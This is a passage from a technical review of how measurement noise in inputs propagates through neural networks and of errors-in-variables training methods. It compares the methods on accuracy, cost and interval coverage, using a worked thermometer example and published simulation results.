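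Kuang and Lin show that replacing a hidden unit's distribution with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance can cause arbitrarily large errors. In their example, a hidden unit outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability. The next unit outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so it always outputs 0. The Gaussian has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so it puts 2.3% of its probability above 3. If the output weight is 100, the true output is always 0, but the calculation gives a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 15.

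Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, go beyond a bell-curve approximation by also tracking higher cumulants, which measure skewness and other departures from a bell shape. On random networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their methods estimated the average output more accurately than sampling with the same amount of computing, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. They conjecture that tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error, relative to the output's variance, at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n the width. Covariance propagation tracks means and covariances, the cumulants of orders 1 and 2, so the conjectured bound on its squared error falls by a factor of four when the width doubles and rises by the same factor when the depth doubles.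 The theory and these tests concern random weights and inputs spread widely around zero, so they are only a rough guide to a trained network that receives a narrow range of inputs around one reading.

### Why the covariances matter

Tracking every covariance takes a lot of computation, and many methods leave covariances out. In *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks*, Shekhovtsov, Flach and Busta (2018) propagate only a mean and a variance for each unit and treat the units in a layer as independent. This takes only a few times as much computation as an ordinary run. They compared the results with estimates from 1,000 Monte Carlo samples in convolutional networks. On a small network for handwritten digits, with a noise variance of 0.01 in each pixel, the calculated standard deviation in the final layer was 0.69 times the Monte Carlo estimate. On a network with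 nine convolutional layers for colour photographs, the ratio was 0.59 after the second convolutional layer, 0.17 after the sixth and 0.07 after the last, where the calculated error bar would be about 14 times too narrow.

The cause is that units in the same layer share inputs, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. For 100 units like the one in the example, with every pair of inputs correlated at 0.5, the sum of the outputs has a standard deviation of 25.5, while the independence assumption gives 4.1. This underestimate compounds with each layer. Dropout noise distorted the estimates less, with a final ratio of 0.69 in the larger network, because dropout adds new independent noise at every layer.

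Even so, Shekhovtsov and colleagues' calculation was better than ignoring the noise. Just before the final step of the larger network, their estimate was on average 1.4 true standard deviations from the real mean, compared with 2.6 for the plug-in output.

Wright and colleagues keep the covariances. They calculate each one as a series in the correlation ρ:

covariance = ρA₁B₁ + (ρ²/2)A₂B₂ + (ρ³/6)A₃B₃ + …

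Here Aₖ is σᵏ times the k-th derivative of the first unit's mean output with respect to μ, and Bₖ is the same for the second unit. For a ReLU, A₁ is σ times the probability that the unit is active. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the first four terms are 0.0476, 0.0155, 0.0006 and 0.0002. Their sum is 0.0639, and the exact value is 0.0640. Over a wide range of means at that correlation, the largest error was 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four. The approximation that earlier researchers used was off by as much as 0.116. Unlike Thompson and McCrory's formula, the series works for many activation functions, although each function requires deriving new terms.

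Wright and colleagues tested the whole procedure on 200 random ReLU networks with 100 units per layer, comparing its results for random input noise with 75,000 Monte Carlo samples per network. The true variance was on average 1.0% larger than the calculated one for networks with four layers and 1.6% larger for eight. On a trained convolutional network for handwritten digits, the difference was less than 1% for every output. A method that approximated the network by a simpler function was off by 38% to 73% on the same outputs. The small but consistent shortfall in the random networks probably comes from the bell-curve assumption.

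### Accuracy and cost compared

Kuang and Lin made the only broad comparison of these methods. They derived exact formulas for step 3 for several activation functions, and for networks whose layers also pass their input through unchanged. They then drew one network from each of 36 random designs and applied three levels of input noise. They scored each method by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its bell curve and the one with the true mean and covariance. At the highest noise level, the median divergence relative to exact moment matching was about 33 for the original unscented transform, 2,000 for the later version that most software uses, and 340 for linearization. The later version's default settings put the points very close to the mean, as in the example above. Even at the lowest noise level, moment matching beat linearization in all 32 cases where linearization gave a finite score.

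Kuang and Lin also prove that for smooth activation functions (which excludes ReLU), halving the input noise generally reduces the error of linearization by a factor of 4 and the error of moment matching by a factor of 16. They measure error as a distance between the output distributions.

Linearization is often more accurate than these ratios suggest, because 340 times a tiny divergence can still be small, and Kuang and Lin designed their networks to stress the methods. Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, found that linearization stayed accurate in trained networks with 1, 5 and 20 hidden layers, even with large noise. Their networks used the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. With noise of up to 1.5 in either direction on each of 31 inputs, the calculated correlations between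 outputs were within 0.05 of those from 100,000 Monte Carlo samples. The output distributions had somewhat heavier tails than the calculation predicted.

Diamzon and Venturi attribute the accuracy to errors that cancel as they pass through the layers. The single-unit example shows how this could happen. Linearization puts the unit's average output 0.20 too low at input means of both −0.5 and +0.5, so the errors of two such units would cancel if the next layer gave them equal and opposite weights. The test networks had learned smooth mathematical operations from a million examples, so the result may not carry over to small networks or to networks with sharp thresholds.

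The costs are easiest to compare on Martin and Elster's wine network, which has 11 inputs and takes about 27,000 multiplications per run.

| Method | Approximate cost, in runs of the wine network | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linearization | 2 to 3 | Units that the noise can switch on or off |
| Variances only | 2 to 3 | Units with correlated errors |
| Unscented transform | 23 | Functions that change between or beyond the points |
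| Full covariance | 265, plus the ReLU formulas | Narrow or very deep networks |
| Monte Carlo | 5,000 for a standard deviation within 1% | Only sampling error |

The computation for full covariance propagation grows with the cube of the layer width, while that for one Monte Carlo run grows with the square, so covariance propagation's speed advantage shrinks in wider layers. For a network this small, 5,000 runs take a fraction of a second, so Monte Carlo is the sensible default. The faster methods are more useful when a device has to compute error bars for thousands of readings per second, or when the calculation is part of training.

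### Networks that feed on their own outputs

Forecasting models often use their prediction of a system's next state as their next input, so any error in the propagated uncertainty feeds back too. In August 2026, Adams and Venturi studied this case in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*. They linearized the network with respect to both its weights and its inputs, which gives an output covariance with three parts, from uncertainty in the inputs, uncertainty in the weights, and the covariance between the two. The covariance between inputs and weights starts at zero but appears after one step, because the same uncertain weights that produced the new input then act on it.

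The main test was the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that are a standard example of chaos. Small errors in its starting point grow about a hundredfold in 5.1 time units, which Adams and Venturi take as the limit of useful prediction. Representing the uncertainty by a single bell curve first overstated the variance and then broke down at about 2 time units, or 200 steps. Using 10 to 20 bell curves did not help much.

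They solved this by following 1,000 separate points, each with its own small bell curve. Every 20 steps they drew a new point from each curve and reset the curves to zero width. The result closely matched 3,000 Monte Carlo samples up to the prediction limit, and 100 points did about as well. Resetting every 10 to 50 steps worked. With longer intervals the linear approximation broke down, and shorter ones erased the uncertainty before it could build up.

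The method scales badly. On a chaotic system with 200 variables, the network had about 300,000 weights, and the covariances between inputs and weights alone took 48 gigabytes. Leaving out those covariances made the variance much too small. A forecast of 500 steps with 100 points took 13 hours. A Monte Carlo forecast with 3,000 samples needs roughly 450 billion multiplications for the same 500 steps, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. The points can run in parallel, as Adams and Venturi point out, and so can Monte Carlo samples.

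### What the calculation leaves out

All these methods calculate how much g(X) varies when X does. A user who wants f(ζ), the value at the true input, also needs g to be close to the true relationship f and X to have the distribution of the true input given the reading.

Thompson and McCrory acknowledge that their calculation ignores uncertainty from training. Adams and Venturi include the spread of the weights, but this still does not cover an error that every trained copy of the network shares. Attenuation is one such error. It flattens the network's slope, and the calculation passes the input noise through that flattened slope.

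The input distribution is just as easy to get wrong. Centring the instrument's specified error on the reading is correct for Berkson error but not for classical error. For a thermometer reading of 25 degrees, this method gives a mean of 25 and a variance of 1, but the true temperature has a mean of 24 and a variance of 0.8. The machine's true output has a mean of 48 and a variance of 3.2, and the table shows what moment propagation gives for it.

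| Network trained on | Input distribution used | Mean output | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact temperatures | Mean 25, variance 1 | 50 | 4 |
| Exact temperatures | Mean 24, variance 0.8 | 48 | 3.2 |
| Noisy readings | Mean 25, variance 1 | 48 | 2.56 |
| Noisy readings | Mean 24, variance 0.8 | 46.4 | 2.05 |

Only the second row is correct. The error in the first row is hard to detect because its 95% intervals contain the true output in 95% of cases over all rooms. The coverage is about 97% at a reading of 20 but only 86% at a reading of 25. In the third row the mean is correct, but the variance is only 0.8 times what it should be, which is the attenuation factor. With very noisy inputs and a factor of 0.5, it would be half what it should be. The last row corrects the reading even though the network has already learned to make the same correction, so the prediction moves towards the average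 twice.

Adding the propagated variance to a learned label variance can instead count the input noise twice. If the network was trained on the noisy readings, its learned variance of 4.2 already includes the thermometer's contribution. Adding 2.56 gives 6.76, and the resulting 95% interval for the next label contains almost 99% of labels.

The two input distributions are nearly the same when the true inputs vary much more than the noise. If the rooms' temperatures had a standard deviation of 10 degrees instead of 2, the average true temperature behind a reading of 25 would be 24.95. When the noise is not small by comparison, the user needs to know the distribution of the true inputs and to have a network that has learned f itself, either from exact inputs or through a training method that accounts for the noise.

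## Training methods that treat the true input as unknown

Passing input noise through a network gives the right answer only if the network has learned the true relationship f, and ordinary training on noisy readings learns a flattened version of f instead. Errors-in-variables training tries to recover f by treating the true input of every training example as another unknown, alongside the weights. Adding artificial noise to the training inputs is simpler, but it makes the flattening worse when the data are already noisy, even though both methods may use random copies of the inputs.

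### Adding noise to the training inputs

Noise injection replaces a training input x with x + η each time training uses it. Here η is a fresh random number with mean zero and variance v, and the label stays the same. Bishop worked out the effect of small noise in 1995. For one input, averaging the squared error over η gives approximately

(y − g(x))² + v g′(x)² − v (y − g(x)) g″(x),

where g′ is the slope of the network's function and g″ its curvature. Near the best fit, the misses y − g(x) average about zero at each x, so the last term drops out. Training then minimizes the usual squared error plus v times the squared slope, which is a penalty on steep functions. For a straight line the result is exact, and the penalty is an ordinary weight penalty.

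Adding noise to the training inputs can prevent overfitting, and noise as large as the instrument's own can also prepare a network for measurement error. Suppose an engineer has exact room temperatures for training, but the network will run on readings from the thermometer whose error has a standard deviation of 1 degree. Adding noise of that size to the exact temperatures gives pairs with the same distribution as real readings and outputs. The network then learns the correct slope for forecasting from readings, 1.6, and a variance output learns the correct total variance, 4.2. In the earlier worked example, with a slope of 2, label noise of 0.1 and input noise of 0.5, a network trained on exact inputs had 95% intervals that covered only 15% of labels when it ran on noisy readings. Noise injection brings the coverage back to 95%.

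The standard deviation also has to be estimated from the noisy copies. If the engineer trains with injected noise but measures the average squared error on the exact inputs, the standard deviation comes out as 0.41 instead of 0.9, and the intervals cover 63% of labels.

Noise injection does harm if the training inputs are already noisy. Injecting noise with a variance of 1 into the thermometer readings has the same effect as the weight penalty of 1 in the earlier example, and lowers the fitted slope from 1.6 to 1.33. Bishop's penalty shows that the injected noise increases attenuation, although Ting writes that it leaves attenuation unchanged because it is centred on the reading. In the other worked example, adding as much noise as the inputs already contain makes the predictions too flat and the intervals too wide, with 98% coverage. Adding noise to noisy readings makes sense only if the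 instrument used for prediction is noisier than the one used for training. The added variance should then equal the difference between the two error variances.

Random noise cannot be removed from a reading, so simulation extrapolation adds more noise in several amounts, fits the model at each level, and extrapolates back to zero noise. Statisticians have used the method since the 1990s, and Hu, Ke and Liu (2020) describe it in *Measurement error models*. With added noise of 0, 1 and 2 times the thermometer's error variance, the fitted slopes are 1.60, 1.33 and 1.14. A quadratic curve through these points reaches 1.94 at −1 times the variance, which corresponds to no noise, and the true slope is 2. The method works with any kind of regression, including a neural network, but it needs a training run for each noise level. Its remaining bias grows with the sixth power of the noise's standard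 deviation, so it works well for small noise but deteriorates quickly as the noise increases.

### Averaging before taking the logarithm

Errors-in-variables training usually starts from the probability of a label given a reading:

p(y given x) = average of p(y given ζ) over the true inputs ζ that could lie behind x.

The loss is the negative logarithm of this average. Noise injection also uses several possible inputs, but it takes the logarithm for each one before averaging.

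It matters a great deal whether the average over possible true inputs is taken before or after the logarithm. Suppose a room has a temperature reading of 25 and a recorded output of 48, and its true temperature is equally likely to be 24 or 26. A model with the correct slope of 2 predicts 48 in one case and 52 in the other. With a meter variance of 1, and leaving out a constant, the two losses are 0 and 8. Noise injection averages them to 4, which pushes the network towards a flatter function that fits both candidates moderately well. Averaging the probabilities first gives a loss of only 0.69, because a true temperature of 24 fits the label exactly and 26 is probably wrong. This loss can therefore favour a steep function, provided that plausible true inputs fit it.

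Nobody can calculate this average exactly for a neural network. The training methods differ mainly in how they approximate it or whether they replace it with a single best guess.

### Sampling true inputs together with weights

Wright's papers of 1998 and 1999 have two versions of the calculation. One extends the Laplace approximation. For small, symmetric input noise with covariance S, Wright showed that the error bar gains another term:

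variance = σ² + gᵀA⁻¹g + hᵀSh,

where the first two terms are the ordinary Laplace error bar and h lists the slopes of the output with respect to the inputs. The new term is the linearization formula from the previous section. With a slope of 2 and an input noise of 0.05 it equals 4 × 0.0025 = 0.01, as much as the label noise contributes in the worked example. Here σ² has to be the variance of the label noise alone, or the error bar counts the input noise twice.

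Wright's other version samples the true inputs jointly with the weights. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that explore a probability distribution by making many small random moves. A sampler for this problem can alternate between two moves:

1. Hold the true inputs fixed and draw new weights, favouring weights that fit the labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and draw a new true input for each example, favouring values that agree with the reading, the label and the population.

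For a room with a reading of 25 and a recorded output of 47, the true temperature can be estimated as 25 degrees from the reading, 20 from the population average, and 47/2 = 23.5 from the output. Weighting each estimate by its precision (1, 0.25 and 4) gives an average of 23.6 degrees with a variance of 0.19. Without the output, the average would be 24 and the variance 0.8. The output therefore greatly reduces uncertainty about the true input during training. A new reading has no recorded output, so the variance for its true input is 0.8.

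After many rounds, the sampled weights describe the relationship between the true input and the output, without attenuation. This takes a lot of computation because each round has to update every true input as well as every weight. For the wine data, that would mean updating about 14,000 true inputs on top of 27,600 weights and constants. Martin and Elster (2021), in *Aleatoric uncertainty for Errors-in-Variables models in deep regression*, call both Markov chain sampling and inverting the Hessian computationally prohibitive for most modern networks.

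### One adjustable input per training example

A method that needs less computation replaces the distribution of each true input with a single estimate, which training adjusts along with the weights. Van Gorp, Schoukens and Pintelon did this for neural networks in 1998 and 2000. Martin and Elster report that it reduced the bias in the weights, at least when each true input was measured repeatedly.

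Ting's method, LatentNN, revives the idea with modern software. It minimizes

Σ (y − f(z))²/σy² + Σ (x − z)²/σx²,

where z is the adjustable guess at the true input of each example, and σy and σx are the standard deviations of the label noise and the input noise. The first sum pulls each z towards a value that explains the label, and the second keeps it near the reading. The procedure is short:

1. Set every z equal to its reading.
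2. Adjust the weights and all the z values together by gradient descent, the usual training algorithm.
3. Apply a weight penalty to the weights only, because the second sum already restrains the z values.
4. Choose the strength of the penalty on a separate validation set.

For a straight line, this is equivalent to Deming regression, a statistical method with an exact solution. In the thermometer example, it gives a slope of exactly 2 if σx and σy are correct. Each z is then 0.2 times the reading plus 0.8 times the temperature calculated from the output. For the room with a reading of 25 and an output of 47, z is 23.8, close to the sampler's average.

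The penalty matters because the z values give the network many extra ways to fit its training labels. Ting chooses the penalty that brings the slope of the predictions against the true labels as close to 1 as possible. This requires nearly exact validation labels, and it tunes the penalty for the same property that Ting's tests then measure. A user with imprecise labels has to use a looser rule, such as checking that neither sum dominates the loss.

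The method adds one extra value for each input of each training example. For 50,000 stars with 100 useful wavelengths each, that is 5 million values, or about 20 megabytes. With full spectra of about 7,000 wavelengths, it is 350 million values, or 1.4 gigabytes. Ting recommends the method for 1,000 to 100,000 examples with 10 to 100 informative inputs, where the true inputs vary about 2 to 10 times as much as the noise. The method can also handle noise that varies between readings or is correlated between inputs, and it extends to classification if the usual classification loss replaces the first sum.

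Using a single best guess for the true input leaves out how uncertain that guess is. Hu and colleagues tried a related approach, in which one network supplied the guesses, and found very large errors with 1,000 or 2,000 training examples. Ting got good results on a different task with 1,000 examples, so sample size alone does not explain these errors.

### An encoder that proposes true inputs

Hu and colleagues keep the average over true inputs and train three networks to approximate it. A fully connected network represents f. An encoder takes a reading and its label and outputs a bell curve of likely true inputs. A normalizing flow, which is a chain of reversible transformations that turns a bell curve into a more complicated distribution, represents the population of true inputs. Training goes as follows:

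1. Train f and the flow as if the readings were exact, to get reasonable starting values.
2. For each training example, draw 50 candidate true inputs from the encoder's bell curve.
3. Give each candidate a weight: the joint probability of the candidate, the reading and the label, divided by the probability with which the encoder proposed it.
4. Average the 50 weights and take minus the logarithm as the loss.
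5. Update all three networks, and set the label variance to a weighted average of the squared misses.

The division in step 3 corrects for the encoder's preferences, so the average approaches the exact one as the number of candidates grows. With one candidate, the method becomes the standard variational autoencoder, a widely used technique for learning hidden variables. This works well only if the encoder's bell curve is close to the truth, which is harder with several inputs because the encoder treats their remaining errors as independent. Using more candidates makes up for a poor encoder, but it also makes the encoder's updates noisier relative to the signal when they are computed the usual way. Hu and colleagues avoid this with a different formula for the updates, which gave clearly smaller errors than the usual one in their comparisons when there were many candidates.

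The user must supply the distribution of the measurement error, which need not be Gaussian. The flow learns the distribution of the true inputs from the data. With few examples or a single input, Hu and colleagues recommend a simpler model of that distribution that allows for several peaks. A single-peaked model did poorly when the input noise was large and the true distribution had two peaks.

### Candidate inputs combined with dropout

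The methods of Ting and of Hu and colleagues learn the function without estimating how uncertain its weights are. Martin and Elster include both sources of uncertainty by combining candidate inputs with Monte Carlo dropout:

1. Fix the ratio δ between the two noise levels, so that σx = δσy.
2. For each training example, draw five candidate true inputs from a bell curve centred on the reading, with standard deviation σx, and one random pattern of switched-off units.
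3. Calculate the probability of the label for each candidate, average the five probabilities and take minus the logarithm. Add dropout's usual penalty on large weights.
4. Train the weights alone with δ at zero, then raise δ in small steps to its full value while also learning σy, and finish training at the full value.

In one of their tests, training took 1,000 passes through the data. The first 300 trained only the weights, and δ rose during the next 20. Drawing five candidates about doubled the training time.

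For a new reading, the method draws candidate inputs and dropout patterns and runs the network on every combination. The variance of the outputs splits into two parts. The epistemic part is the variance across dropout patterns, averaged over candidates. The aleatoric part is the variance, across candidates, of each candidate's average output. Suppose one candidate gives outputs of 47 and 49 under two dropout patterns, and another gives 50 and 52 under the same patterns. The epistemic part is 1, since the variance across patterns is 1 for both candidates. The aleatoric part is 2.25, the variance of the averages 48 and 51. The total variance for f(ζ) is 3.25. A user who wants an interval for the label adds σy² to this total.

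(The printed algorithm divides by the number of runs minus one outside the square root instead of inside it. Anyone who copies it literally will get error bars about 22 times too small for 500 runs.)

The aleatoric part of the uncertainty may be estimated from very few draws. In their second paper, Martin and Elster used 100 dropout patterns but only five candidate inputs at evaluation. A standard deviation estimated from five draws has a sampling error of about 35%, the same as for an ensemble of five networks.

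This method widens the error bars but does not fix the slope. For a straight line with candidates scattered around the reading, averaging over the candidates gives the label a mean of exactly bx and a variance of exactly b²σx² + σy², where b is the slope and x is measured from its average. Training can adjust σy to get the right total variance for any slope, so the best slope is the one from ordinary least squares. In the thermometer example it stays at 1.6. With δ set to its true value of 1, the stated variance of the machine's real output is 3.02 instead of 3.2, so the 95% interval covers about 94% of real outputs. This agrees with Martin and Elster's tests, in which predictions barely changed but the error bars covered the true values far more often.

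The slope stays flat because Martin and Elster treat all true inputs as equally likely before the reading, so the candidates for a reading of 25 scatter around 25, as they would with Berkson error. Their first paper also gives the formula for a bell-shaped population. With the rooms' true spread, that formula centres the candidates on 24 with a variance of 0.8, and the fit recovers a slope of 2. Faller, Martin and Elster (2025), in *Deep Errors-in-Variables Using a Diffusion Model*, draw the candidates for image classification from a diffusion model, which generates realistic images by removing noise in steps. This model takes the place of the average and spread of room temperatures in the thermometer example. They found that training it on clean images from a substitute dataset can be enough to improve predictions on noisy ones.

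In their second paper, Martin and Elster drop the ratio, fix σx before training, and regularly reset σy to the typical error on the training labels. That error already includes the effect of the input noise, so the method counts the noise twice. If σx is 1 in the thermometer example, the slope falls to about 1.5, and the 95% intervals cover about 90% of the real outputs and 98% of the recorded ones. The double counting has little effect when σx is small, and for most of their real datasets they use a σx of 0.05 on inputs scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

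### A network that learns to denoise

*DnNP* adds a small denoising network in front of a neural process, the kind of model that learns from many related tasks. For each reading, the denoiser outputs a distribution over the true input, and the rest of the model uses a sample from it. The training objective has four parts:

- The predicted labels should fit the recorded ones.
- The denoised input should be plausible given the reading and the known noise.
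- The denoiser's distribution should stay close to an assumed population of true inputs.
- The model's description of a task should change little when the target labels are added to the few example points.

Because the denoiser is small, training and prediction take about as long as for an ordinary neural process. For a new reading, the model samples a denoised input and a task description, predicts the label, and repeats. The denoiser can skip any input that the user knows to be exact.

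Unlike the encoder of Hu and colleagues, this denoiser does not receive the label, and the objective averages logarithms over its samples. This can make the denoiser too confident. If the rest of the model is already correct for the thermometer, with a slope of 2 and a meter variance of 1, the best denoiser under this objective correctly centres its distribution on 24 for a reading of 25. But its variance is 0.19, which would be right only after seeing the label, instead of 0.8. The 95% intervals for new labels would then cover about 80% of them.

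A user can counter this by putting more weight on the term that keeps the denoiser close to the population, and the paper tunes that weight by how well the model forecasts held-out labels. In this example, multiplying the term by 5 restores the variance of 0.8 but moves the centre from 24 to 23.4. The paper's theorem that its model can match the correct forecast assumes a denoiser that already gives the exact distribution of the true input, which training does not necessarily produce.

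### Where the size of the input noise comes from

All of these methods require the size of the input noise, which often can't be determined from ordinary training data. In the thermometer example, the readings have a variance of 5, the recorded outputs have a variance of 17, and their covariance is 8. Every row of the table gives exactly these values.

| Thermometer's error variance | Variance of true temperatures | Slope | Meter's error variance |
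|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.78 | 2.78 |
| 1 (true) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.24 | 3.76 | 2.125 | 0 |

With bell-shaped distributions, no amount of such data can choose between the rows, but it does limit the slope to between 1.6 and 2.125.

Training tends to push σx to zero if σx is unconstrained. Martin and Elster often found this in their examples, and they explain it using the case where the true inputs are free parameters. The probability density of a reading x under a bell curve centred on the guess z is highest when z = x, and it then grows without limit as the curve narrows. Training can therefore improve the fit indefinitely by setting each z to x and shrinking σx, as long as no two examples have the same reading and different labels. The result is the plug-in model, which treats every reading as exact. A small learned σx is therefore not evidence that the inputs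 are accurate.

Repeated readings prevent this collapse, because one true temperature cannot equal both 24.1 and 25.5. They also provide a direct estimate of the noise, since the error variance is half the average squared difference between two readings of the same room. Measuring a hundred rooms twice gives the standard deviation to within about 7%. But any constant error in the thermometer cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other, so this method cannot detect it. Martin and Elster also point out that most deep learning datasets have no repeated readings.

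Instrument specifications are easier to get, and *DnNP* takes its noise levels from them, with accuracies of ±0.2 °C and ±1.8% relative humidity for one set of sensors and ±0.5 °C and ±2% for another. These figures may not be standard deviations. If a manufacturer means that 95% of readings fall within ±0.2 °C, the standard deviation is about 0.1 °C, and using 0.2 °C makes the variance four times too large. An accuracy figure may also include a constant offset in each sensor, which the model treats as new random noise in each reading. The paper acknowledges that the model does not capture sensor bias shared between nearby locations.

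The effect of assuming the wrong input noise level depends on the method. With LatentNN, only the ratio of σx to σy affects the fitted line. Halving the assumed σx in the thermometer example gives a slope of 1.82, and doubling it gives 2.09, both closer to 2 than the plug-in fit. *DnNP* also reports little change in accuracy on simulated data when the assumed noise was between half and twice the true value.

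Martin and Elster's fixed ratio δ requires less information than a value for σx, but the user still has to choose it. They suggest δ = 1 if inputs and labels are scaled to the same spread and both are probably noisy. They expect the best value to be slightly below the true ratio, because the learned σy also absorbs the network's own misfit. Comparing test-label errors across several values can rule out a δ that is far too large, but it cannot identify the right one, because networks trained with many different noise levels predict the labels equally well. When Martin and Elster fixed σx instead, they had to halve it from 0.05 for the naval propulsion dataset because the error was intolerable.

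*DnNP* seems to contradict this, because in simulations with one input it learned σx jointly with the model. The learned value rose with the true one and was slightly too high. That test was easier than the thermometer problem in several ways. The functions were curved, and the model learned from 10,000 related tasks. The description of the test also mentions noise only in the few example points of each task. If the target inputs were exact, their labels showed the undistorted functions, and the model could estimate the noise by comparing the two sets of points. A single table of noisy readings doesn't allow such a comparison. The method of Evdokimov and Zeleneev instead compares groups of cases that share the same relationship but have different populations.

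### What the user gets for a new reading

The table compares the methods for a new reading without a label.

| Method | True inputs during training | Source of the noise level | Cost of training | Result for a new reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | Random copies of each input | Chosen by the user | About one ordinary run | Prediction, and an error bar for labels with a variance output |
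| Laplace with an input term | Averaged by linearization | Noise model from the user | One run and an inverse Hessian | Prediction and error bar |
| Joint sampling | Sampled along with the weights | Noise model from the user | Many passes, updating every true input | Prediction and error bar |
| LatentNN | One adjustable value per input | σx and σy from the user | One run, with extra values for every example | Prediction only |
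| Encoder and flow | 50 weighted candidates | Error distribution from the user | Three networks trained together | The function f only |
| Candidates with dropout | Five candidates | Fixed ratio or fixed σx | About two ordinary runs | Prediction and error bar |
| *DnNP* | One sample from a denoiser | Specification, or learned | About one ordinary run | Prediction and error bar |

To predict with LatentNN, Ting feeds the reading straight into the corrected network. For a reading of 25, the network returns 50, although rooms with that reading produce 48 on average. This suits an astronomer who wants predictions for the rarest stars to be right on average, but it gives a larger typical error than the plug-in network when the goal is only to forecast from the next reading.

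The missing step is to draw true temperatures from their distribution given the reading and run the corrected network on each, which gives the correct mean of 48 and variance of 3.2. Adding the meter's variance gives the right interval for the label. Hu and colleagues' method already has what this step needs, because it learns the population distribution and the user supplies the error distribution. Neither method includes uncertainty about the weights. Training several copies from different random starts would capture some of it, but would take several times as much computation.

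Keeping the function separate from the population also helps when the network is used in another building. In the building where rooms average 26 degrees, the same corrected network gives the right output of 50.4 for a reading of 25 after updating only the population. The plug-in network and the dropout method with its flat population both still predict 48, because their slope of 1.6 depends on the old building's temperatures.

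## Regression experiments where the true answer is known

Errors-in-variables training is supposed to produce a less flattened function, intervals that contain the value f(ζ) at the true input ζ, or both. Ordinary data cannot confirm either, because f and ζ are unknown. In a simulation, the researcher chooses f, draws the true inputs, and adds noise to the inputs and outputs to make the readings and labels. The network receives only the noisy values, but the researcher can use the true ones to count how often an interval contains f(ζ). With 1,000 test cases, this count measures a coverage of 95% to within about 1.4 percentage points.

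Simulations cannot show what real noise is like. In nearly all the experiments below, the noise is bell-shaped, independent between readings and equally large everywhere, and the method is given its correct size or a value close to it. The methods assume the same things, so the experiments show how well they work when their assumptions hold. If the thermometer from the earlier sections drifts one degree high after training, a 95% interval that was correct before the drift contains the machine's true output only about 85% of the time, and no simulation with zero-mean noise would reveal this. Martin and Elster leave tests with a wrongly assumed noise level, or with noise that is not bell-shaped, to future work.

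### Coverage with and without a model of the input noise

In their first paper, Martin and Elster trained two networks on the same simulated data. One was a plug-in network with Monte Carlo dropout. The other also used dropout, but drew candidate true inputs around each reading as well. They repeated everything 20 times with different random seeds.

One dataset had 300 points from a sombrero-shaped curve, with a peak of 1 in the middle and a dip to about −0.45 on either side. The true inputs were spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the label noise had a standard deviation of 0.30. The other dataset had 100,000 points from a function of five inputs, a random polynomial multiplied by an oscillating factor. The typical errors in the table are measured against noisy labels, and coverage is the share of true outputs inside an interval meant to contain 95% of them.

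| Function | Input noise | Typical error, plug-in | Typical error, errors-in-variables | Coverage, plug-in | Coverage, errors-in-variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sombrero curve | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 90% | 97% |
| Sombrero curve | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 82% | 93% |
| Sombrero curve | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 72% | 91% |
| Five inputs | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 80% | 96% |
| Five inputs | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 63% | 92% |
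| Five inputs | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 42% | 79% |

The errors-in-variables network's intervals contain the truth far more often than the other network's, and the gap widens as the input noise grows. The two networks predict almost equally well, with the errors-in-variables network slightly worse on the five-input function, so prediction error alone would give no reason to model the input noise.

On the sombrero curve, the plug-in network's coverage is low mainly because its intervals leave out the effect of the reading error. Where the curve is steepest, it changes by 5.5 units per unit of input, so a reading error of 0.1 moves the output by about half a unit, which is more than the label noise. Poor fitting is not the main cause, because the best possible forecast from a noisy reading would have typical errors of about 0.32, 0.34 and 0.38 at the three noise levels, and the plug-in network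 came within 0.02 of each.

Both networks underestimate the top of the peak. Some shortfall is unavoidable, because a reading near the peak could have come from either side of it, where the true values are lower. With an input noise of 0.07, even the best possible forecast averages about 0.80 at the centre, where the true value is 1.

The conditions also favoured the errors-in-variables network. It scatters candidate true inputs around the noisy reading, which is correct when true inputs are spread evenly over a range much wider than the noise, as on the sombrero curve. Martin and Elster also set the ratio of input noise to label noise at 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30, just below the true values of 0.17, 0.23 and 0.33. Even so, coverage on the five-input function fell to 79% at the highest noise level.

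### What a label-variance term would have changed

The plug-in intervals in the table contain only epistemic uncertainty. Many users would also add the label variance, and the published figures are enough to estimate the effect.

For the five-input function at an input noise of 0.10, the plug-in network's typical error against the noisy labels is 0.80. Removing the label noise of 0.30 leaves an error of √(0.80² − 0.30²) ≈ 0.74 against the true outputs. If the network's predictive standard deviation were 0.80, its 95% interval would be ±1.57. With roughly bell-shaped errors, this interval would contain about 96% of the true outputs, compared with 42% for the epistemic interval and 79% for the errors-in-variables interval. An ordinary variance term would therefore have covered the true outputs better than the model of input noise did, although the errors-in-variables network could add the same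 term.

On the sombrero curve at the same noise level, the full interval would be ±0.74 and would contain between 98% and 99% of the true outputs. An average width of about ±0.45 would be enough. Modelling the input noise is useful here because it lets a user who wants f(ζ) leave out the label noise.

Martin and Elster's later paper, published in *Neural Processing Letters* in August 2023, contains neither of these tests. It uses four one-dimensional curves instead, with 10 training runs for each method. The last column below multiplies the root-mean-square slope of each curve by its input noise, which roughly estimates the output error that the noise causes.

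| Curve | f(ζ) | Examples | Input noise | Label noise | Output error from input noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ζ | 500 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Quadratic | ζ² | 500 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Cubic | ζ³ | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Sine | ζ + sin 2πζ + sin 4πζ | 2,000 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

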